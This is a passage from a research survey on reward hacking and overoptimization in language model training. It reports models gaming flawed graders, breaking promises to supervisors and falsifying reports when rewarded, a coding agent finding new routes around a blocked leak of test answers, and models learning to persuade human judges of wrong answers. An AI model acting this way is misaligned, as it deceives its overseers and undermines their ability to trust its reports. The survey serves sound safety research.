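In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. They used a 12-million-parameter proxy for this comparison and saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter one. One hypothesis they offer is that a larger policy is a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, which would improve its starting point without adding optimization power.

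Two sizes can't establish a trend, and later results differ on its direction. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. It overoptimized almost immediately, while a policy with 6.9 billion was much less prone to it. The smaller policy also relied more on simple features such as length. But in direct alignment the policy serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a better proxy, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger optimizer.

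*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using the same proxy for all three: a weak model that checked answers against a list of criteria. During training, a reference panel of judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak model had newly credited. This share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes, though the panel scored the larger policies higher.

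Raychev and colleagues found that the largest policy reached its highest gold rating first when the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. With a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller policies at about step 460, near the end of the run. The largest policy also had the highest peak, so it was the best choice for a developer who stopped training at the right time. When the judge gave only a verdict, the largest policy kept improving until about step 450.

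The early peak could mean that a larger policy exploits a flawed judge more efficiently, or only that it changes more with each training step. In Gao and colleagues' runs, however, the larger policy changed less after the same number of steps. These studies don't support a general rule that larger policies overoptimize more, and they cover only policies of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Better proxies

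If different reward models make different mistakes, then when one overrates an answer, the others may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues and found that combining several reward models reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles helped. They worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, policies still earned undeserved scores, because all the members made similar errors.

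Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a formula. If each of J judges has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and a hundred reduce it by just under 50%. Adding more judges can never reduce it by more than half, because averaging removes only the errors the judges don't share.

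Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the error they share either. If all of them overrate confident answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if confident answers really were better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the harm from searching K candidates when the errors are light-tailed. The selected candidate's expected true value falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2√(2v log K), where v is an upper limit on how widely the averaged error spreads. Reducing v by 40% lowers this bound by only 23%. The bound grows with K, but the selected candidate's true value need not fall, because the best candidate in a larger pool is usually better.

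Another remedy is to retrain the proxy on answers from the optimized policy. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If a run of total distance d consists of k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, one round ends at −1.5 and four rounds at 5.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds.

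Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances, though some overoptimization remained. Gains were small after the third round.

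The best method was to train each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the policy from its original state. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula assumes, but it worked worst because policies that had already overoptimized rarely recovered. The benefit therefore came from a better proxy, partly because it was trained on more data. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one when the proxies were small, but with proxies of 160 million parameters it came close to the method that pooled all the data.

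More data also justifies a larger search. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the recommended KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and by their rule that 500-fold increase justifies about 6.2 more nats, or a search about 500 times as large. The theory explains the height of the peak but not the fall after it.

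The rise and fall in true reward is now well established, having appeared under best-of-n, reinforcement learning and direct alignment. Larger proxies and more comparisons usually reduce the harm. The exact formulas are less well established, and a developer can't use them to decide in advance where to stop, because estimating α and β requires measuring the true reward under optimization.

### Measured tails

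In the tail theorems discussed earlier, the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by a chat model, Llama 7B.

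Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chat model's text both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on the chat model's text, because a developer would start from a policy like the chat model rather than from random tokens.

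Sampling can miss very rare outputs, so they also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best sequence they found scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would write it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model and raise average reward by only about 0.02. The catastrophic low-KL policies in the theorems require rare outputs with enormous scores, and this search found none.

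These measurements describe the proxy's scores but not its errors, because there was no true reward to compare the scores with. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about one-in-a-million events. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a better search might find heavier tails. Two reward models are also a small sample. Even with light tails, a proxy isn't necessarily safe if its errors depend on the true value.

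### Does accuracy predict robustness?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Gao and colleagues tested a related hypothesis, that two reward models with the same validation loss (error on held-out comparisons) would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data. They measured the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling and called the evidence weak.

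Rafailov and colleagues studied three direct alignment algorithms. For two of them, they found little or no correlation between the accuracy of the implicit reward model and the quality of the policy. The third showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy may not be enough to train a policy well. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the policy gets almost no signal about which way to change. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance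 by a factor of 1,000 increases this minimum time tenfold.

To test this, they compressed a gold reward model's scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but had low variance, and it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on some proxies worked better than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was 0.94 for the average of variance and an overall measure of accuracy.

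Across all six models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the policy's own answers and the gain in proxy reward was only 0.14, but this low figure depends heavily on the artificial model. Without that model, the correlation would be exactly 1. The five ordinary proxies ranked in the same order by this accuracy as by variance. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail as a guide, but ordinary reward models may seldom be both as accurate and as uninformative as the artificial one.

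Razin and colleagues mainly measured how fast the gold reward rose over a few passes, which is different from measuring robustness. They note that a proxy's advantage may not last, because the gold reward can level off sooner and then fall. Accurate reward models reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. For best-of-n, which uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

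It also matters which answers the accuracy test uses. The proxy trained entirely on other models' answers ranked 76% of such answers correctly but only 59% of the policy's own. The proxy trained entirely on the policy's own answers correctly ranked 63% of other models' answers and 66% of the policy's own. Reward models that did well on other models' answers and badly on the policy's own were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that good predictions on the training data don't guarantee good predictions on the answers that optimization favours.

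Raychev and colleagues found the most direct example of more accurate judges training worse policies. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. In another test, they saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

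This reversal may partly reflect the choice of gold model, which was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it picked the verdict-only story 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. A gold model that rates such a policy highly may be rewarding a trick. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse.

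A reward model can also rank nearly all pairs correctly and still fail under strong optimization, if its few errors are at the top of its scale. Suppose that half of a robot's attempts succeed and score 0.8, while 45% fail and score less. In the other 5%, the robot moves the wrong object and scores 0.95. The reward model ranks a success above a failure in 90% of pairs. Best-of-4 raises the success rate from 50% to 77%, but best-of-64 lowers it to 4%, because the robot almost always moves the wrong object in at least one of 64 attempts.

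*CriticHack* (2026) describes this pattern in a real reward model for robots. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average. This was true of both successes and wrong-object failures, so the rising success rate hid the growing number of these failures. Under strong optimization, how common an outcome becomes depends instead on its share of the very highest scores. In one case wrong-object failures received those scores, and the success rate fell. An accuracy test focused on the highest-scoring outputs could give warning of this, but it would need enough samples to find them and a reliable way to judge whether they had succeeded.

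## Experiments that strengthen the agent and hold the proxy fixed

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic attempt to give the same flawed reward to agents of increasing strength. It used small neural networks in simulators. Most of the reward-model experiments instead varied the proxy or how far the policy moved.

### Nine flawed rewards

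Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments, in which agents drove cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards with known flaws, trained agents on them, and scored the agents by the true reward. They measured an agent's strength mainly by the size of its network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

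| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward as the network grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Wrong weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Wrong weights | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of journey time | Substituted concept | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Restricted scope | Abrupt fall |
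| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Wrong weights | No fall |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Substituted concept | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Rewards surviving without shooting, in place of points | Substituted concept | No fall |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Substituted concept | Gradual fall |

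True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some network size. The best-known case uses speed in place of journey time. The agent controls a car that must merge onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

Stopping a merging car can raise the average speed. In an invented example, nine highway cars travel at 25 metres per second, and if a tenth merges, all ten travel at 20. If the tenth car stops instead, the average is 9 × 25/10 = 22.5, but that car never finishes its journey. With only four highway cars to each merging car, stopping would gain nothing, because 4 × 25/5 is also 20. Stopping the car to raise the average is an extremal failure, since average speed tracks journey time only while every car keeps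 moving. It is also a causal failure, because keeping a car off the highway raises average speed without shortening that car's journey.

The COVID case resembles what the theory of omitted features describes. Larger networks tightened restrictions before many people were in hospital. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it imposed strict rules when the public could see little reason for them. The proxy gave no weight to the resulting political damage.

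The kind of flaw in the proxy seems to matter. The true reward fell in one of four cases with wrong weights, three of four with a substituted concept, and the only case with a restricted scope. A proxy with the wrong weights still gives some reward for every part of the goal, which may explain the difference. But nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and three of the five falls come from the traffic simulator. A substituted concept did no harm in Riverraid, where larger networks shot less but survived longer and so collected more points.

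Some of the falls also depend on what counts as the true goal. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so the treatment cost more even after allowing for fewer hospital visits. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge it from the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient who cared mainly about health would prefer the larger network.

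A low correlation between proxy and goal doesn't explain most of the results. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again when each agent reached its highest proxy score. It was usually lower for the trained agents but still strongly positive, and it was negative only when the proxy used speed in place of journey time. That case also showed some of the worst hacking, while pairs of rewards with very high correlations showed none. Correlation was a rough guide to the risk of hacking, but a strong positive correlation didn't rule out a fall in the true reward.

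The results for the other measures of strength are less consistent. With the Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks did no harm with the same proxy. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and more testing of the population lowered it slightly in the COVID simulator. The proxy score stayed about the same in the traffic and COVID tests, so it isn't clear that the agents had become better at optimizing the proxy. They may only have reached the same score through behavior that earned less true reward.

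The abrupt falls are worrying because they can't be predicted from results with smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector had, on at least one task, less than a 60% chance of ranking a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Before and after reasoning training

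Unlike Pan's networks, which had no concept of a grader, language models can infer how someone is likely to score them, which makes adversarial failure possible. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the scoring script checks little more than the format of the answers. The model games the script if it makes up an answer without mentioning the missing description. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

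They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The pairs were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of OLMo 3 32B. The later model gamed the settings more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and R1. The exploit rate rose by an average of 301% in the three coding settings, compared with 43% in the other five.

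These increases could reflect greater power, a learned habit of gaming, or both. Two of the coding settings give the model a programming problem with one faulty test, which expects a wrong answer. The model counts as gaming the setting if its program passes every test, including the faulty one, which usually requires solving the real problem as well. If a model solves 40% of the problems and special-cases the faulty test in half of those, its exploit rate is 20%. If training raises the share it solves to 80% and it still special-cases half, the exploit rate doubles although the model is no more inclined to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed a similar effect in the data-entry setting, where the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to cheat.

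Skill matters less in the two multiple-choice settings, where the prompt states which bad answer will score well. But an increase in such settings could still mean either that the models learned to exploit flawed tests during training and carried the habit over, or that training taught them a way of reasoning that makes exploits easier to notice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

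Varying reasoning effort gives a cleaner comparison because the trained model stays the same and only thinks for longer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues raised the reasoning limit from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens for three models and switched effort from "low" to "high" for three others. All six gamed more at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other level.

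More thinking therefore has a weak and mixed effect on a model whose training stays fixed. This hints that training changes inclinations as well as abilities, though a sixfold increase in thinking may add less power than reasoning training does. The settings also provide little evidence about overall true value. They are designed to reward bad behaviour, so a model could game them more often and still be more useful on ordinary work.

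### Learning to follow the grader

Inclination is hard to test directly because a model inclined to do what its developers intend and a model inclined to seek a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos which imply, for instance, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They train a second copy on documents that imply the reverse. If each copy's code follows the grader's supposed preference, they call the model *reward-seeking*.

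They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to build its o3 model. The run included no safety training, so the public never used these versions. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints merely absorb the documents better.

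In another experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% |
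| Late | 9% | 87% |

More training made the model behave worse under a bad grader and better under a good one. A model that follows its grader closely is only as honest as the grader rewards it for being, so flaws in the grader matter more. Højmark and colleagues found a similar widening gap in behavior between good and bad graders in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

The evidence is limited to a single training run and mostly to short programming tasks. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and uncertain in the other two. Simpler measures show little difference between the checkpoints. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. The documents may also have had side effects, since both versions made the early checkpoint break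 its promise less often than before.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with hackable tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. This training increased the grader's influence over one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit them. This makes the habit explanation of the before-and-after pairs more plausible, though it doesn't show how much of the increase in those pairs came from habit.

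Reward-seeking is a change in what the agent pursues, so it belongs with adversarial failure. Most theories of optimization power describe growth in ability instead. In the earlier model of honest work and exploits, reward-seeking corresponds to a weaker reluctance to cheat, whereas greater skill makes the exploit easier.

### Longer training against a leaky test

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks based on real bug reports from GitHub projects. Because the projects have since fixed the bugs, an agent can sometimes find the answer in a project's later history. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes removing the obvious routes to this history before training a coding agent by reinforcement learning. Late in training, the agent found other routes, either reconnecting its local copy of the project to GitHub or downloading the history with general-purpose tools.

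The team blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a word associated with network access, and told the agent that it had tried something forbidden. They couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it for legitimate work such as installing software. When they inspected transcripts by hand, they found that the block had effectively eliminated the cheating. The agent's SWE-bench performance still improved with the block in place, and it learned to work for longer, averaging 130 turns per task instead of 50.

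The Qwen team plotted performance against training steps with and without the block, and attribute the new exploits to growing capability. But the agent also had more chances to try unusual commands as training went on, and successful ones earned reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls it almost tautological that training strengthens cheating that succeeds. We also can't tell from the curve without the block whether true skill fell, because copied fixes were counted as successes. The experiment shows that the proxy gap grew because the agent manipulated the measure directly. This is causal failure, and possibly adversarial failure too if the agent understood what the test was for.

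*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same leak in a training run with Qwen3-32B. Its developers counted commands associated with reading later history, such as one that lists every commit. This count measures attempts, including innocent uses of those commands, but not how much they helped the agent.

Other experiments tracked a separate measure of quality while training continued against a fixed grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained with the weak grader reached its best result on an outside medical benchmark at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain, though its training reward had kept rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also holds an imperfect checker fixed and reports that the reward can rise while correctness falls. Both are cases of negative scaling, but longer training improves a policy's ability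 and also selects for whatever the grader mistakenly accepts, so these experiments don't show what would happen to a policy that was more able from the start.

### When training fails to produce hacking

Training against a flawed grader doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some as simple as inserting a particular comment. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems, using many variations of the training method. Although the problem descriptions contained hints, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a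 solution that were wrong but passed inadequate tests.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to, so a measure of optimization power based only on ability would not have distinguished them.

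The starting point can matter a great deal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models first learned from synthetic examples and then went through reinforcement learning in an environment where they could hack the reward. The hacking spread to problems outside that environment. On a separate coding benchmark, Qwen3-8B, one of the models EleutherAI struggled with, hacked in 3% of cases after the first stage and 17% after the second. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% before either stage to 38% after both.

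But a low rate of hacking before training doesn't guarantee a long delay. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a policy's sampled outputs hack. Some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach this point. Even with the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the task order or the number of attempts per task could move the onset substantially. So EleutherAI's negative result shows that hacking is not automatic, but a different training recipe might have led to hacking. This sensitivity also complicates comparisons between small and large policies, because a recipe that suits one size may delay hacking in another.

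### Larger policies under the same reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model judged whether each response hacked the reward, and compared the response's quality with that of a response from the same model before reinforcement learning.

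The hacking rate fell with policy size, from 42.6% for the smallest to 33.2%, 19.1% and 18.3%, the opposite of the trend in Pan's failing cases. But training made all four policies worse. Average quality fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale for the smallest policy and by 0.64 for the largest. Even at the largest size, 54.9% of responses were worse than before training. A developer who compared only the trained policies would see larger ones hacking less and might not notice the decline in quality.

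The trend may exist because refusing takes no skill, so the larger policies had no advantage in finding the exploit. In Pan's traffic example, by contrast, only the larger networks found the exploit. For the smallest policy, quality declined steadily as the reward rose, without the initial improvement that usually precedes extremal failure. This fits causal failure better, because the policy changed the form of its answers, which the reward measured, but not their substance.

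Yao and colleagues also tried a reward that checked answers against reference answers. With this reward, average quality improved at every size, by 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points from the smallest policy to the largest. Changing the reward reversed the decline in average quality, which no increase in policy size had done, but the largest policy still gave worse responses than before in 26.4% of cases.

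The training algorithm also affected the hacking rate. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 for anything else. Among the 2-billion-parameter policies, the RLOO algorithm reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Across the sizes tested, RLOO's hacking rate was 67 to 68%, compared with 48 to 53% for GRPO. DAPO's rate was about the same as RLOO's at 2 billion parameters but fell to 45.5% at 8 billion. The effect of policy size therefore depends on the algorithm, and a faster algorithm can lead to more hacking than a larger policy.

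Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used simple grid worlds that give the agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one, the agent should complete laps of a boat course but earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game, settled into stepping on and off the same tile. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. At every size, training raised the visible reward but didn't improve the hidden score, and sometimes made the hidden score worse. They think the models were competent enough from the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and so stopped exploring before they found the safe one. As in the theory of omitted features, the visible reward leaves out part of the goal, but the theory assumes that the optimizer searches well,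 and these agents failed partly because they searched poorly.

These results, like the near-identical curves that Gao and colleagues found for two policy sizes, give no general rule about size. The effect depends on what the extra ability makes easier. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model earns reward for declaring that a statement is derivable or that a program is correct, even if the claim is false, and it doesn't have to give evidence. The alternative is to refute the claim with a certificate, such as a counterexample, which a program can check. Models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less, because bluffing was equally easy for every model and the extra ability made the honest work easier. The paper contrasts this with Pan's result, in which a more capable policy exploited the reward more.

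## Experiments with evaluators weaker than the model they judge

The *evaluator gap* is how much more capable the optimized model is than the person, model or test that judges it. If the gap predicted failure, developers could estimate the gap before training and know how much to trust the evaluator's score.

A judge weaker than the model can miss errors it doesn't know how to recognise. A reviewer who has never heard of a certain kind of bug will approve programs that contain it, even if nobody tried to hide it. If such errors occur at random, this is regressional failure. The model can also learn what convinces the judge, because training rewards approval. If a confident tone wins approval without making answers more accurate, this is causal failure. It becomes adversarial if the model pursues approval as a goal and understands that someone is judging it.

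### People as judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

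The reading model was trained against one of two reward models. The task-specific one predicted people's judgments of arguments on this kind of question, and the general one predicted users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

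| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so the proxy gap widened without negative scaling. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time. They tried no less hard than before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

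After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more plausible, and its arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. The programming model's code became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed more of the full set, 58.3%, but its clearer layout made its mistake easy to find.

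Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy then improved, and the judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause rather than reinforcement learning itself. Learned persuasion explains the results better than errors the judges could not detect from the start, because after training with the flawed reward, the judges approved more wrong outputs even on questions the model had also gotten wrong before training.

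The experiment didn't vary the judges' ability, so it doesn't show whether a larger gap makes this worse. There may not have been a gap in ability. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people working without a time limit, so the judges' main handicap was probably time. The models trained against a stand-in for human judgment rather than these judges, and learning to persuade it also made them more persuasive to people.

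### How success varies with the gap

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judges with four language models of different strengths. The strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, advised all four judges, including another copy of itself, on nine sets of two-option questions. In one arrangement, the adviser argued for the answer it selected as correct. Its selection was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but its arguments were just as convincing to the judges when it was wrong.

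A judge's approval carries no information about whether an argument is right if the judge accepts right and wrong arguments equally often. Suppose an adviser is right 84% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of its right arguments and 80% of its wrong ones. Then 84% of the accepted arguments are right, the same share as before the judge reviewed them. A developer who trained the adviser on this judge's approval would be rewarding only persuasion.

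Judges caught wrong answers much more often when a second copy of Gemini argued the other side, but they also rejected more right ones. The benefit of debate over answering unaided did not grow steadily with the gap in strength between judge and debater. On questions where both had the same information, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate than without it, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better. Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments. More persuasive debaters made judges slightly more accurate on some tasks, so a stronger model doesn't always make judging harder. These experiments involved no training, so they don't show the effects of anything a model would learn about its judge.

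Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate a curve relating the gap to the judge's success. They use Elo ratings, a scale from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. This is the earlier suggester-and-verifier formula, with skill equal to 10 raised to the power of rating/400. Each model's Chatbot Arena rating served as the measure of its general ability. Models then played four games against each other, and each received separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. In Debate, a judge must pick the true side. In Mafia, a party game, villagers must identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer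 looks for a flaw that another model has planted in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI system in a role-played story.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability on the opponent | Effect on the overseer | Overseer's success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Almost none | Improves | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improves | Improves faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves | Improves more slowly | 10.0% |
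| Wargames | Almost none | Improves | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the others mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are also best cases, since they assume that the overseer can use a chain of intermediate models, where each model checks a slightly stronger one that, once checked, is used to check the next, and that the developer picks the chain length most likely to succeed.

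The curves differ because the same gain in general ability raises the opponent's and overseer's game ratings by different amounts. Suppose that in some game the opponent gains one rating point for each point of general ability and the overseer gains half a point. If the two start with equal ratings in the game and both gain 400 points of general ability, the opponent moves 200 points ahead and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%, even though the gap in general ability hasn't changed. Engels and colleagues also expect each curve to be flat below some minimum ability and above the point where there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses.

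In Debate and Wargames, the opponent's curve was close to flat, so a more capable opponent made little difference when the overseer stayed the same. Results depended on the overseer's own ability rather than on the gap between the two. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did win more, mostly because more of their altered programs worked. Once a program worked, the reviewer was no more likely to miss a strong model's flaw than a weak one's. Researchers had told these models to play an adversary, and models that drift towards persuasion during training may behave differently.

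### Training against judges of several strengths

The most direct test is to train the same policy against different judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) did this with school mathematics problems, using policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions. The results below are for the smaller policy, which began at 33% accuracy.

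| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
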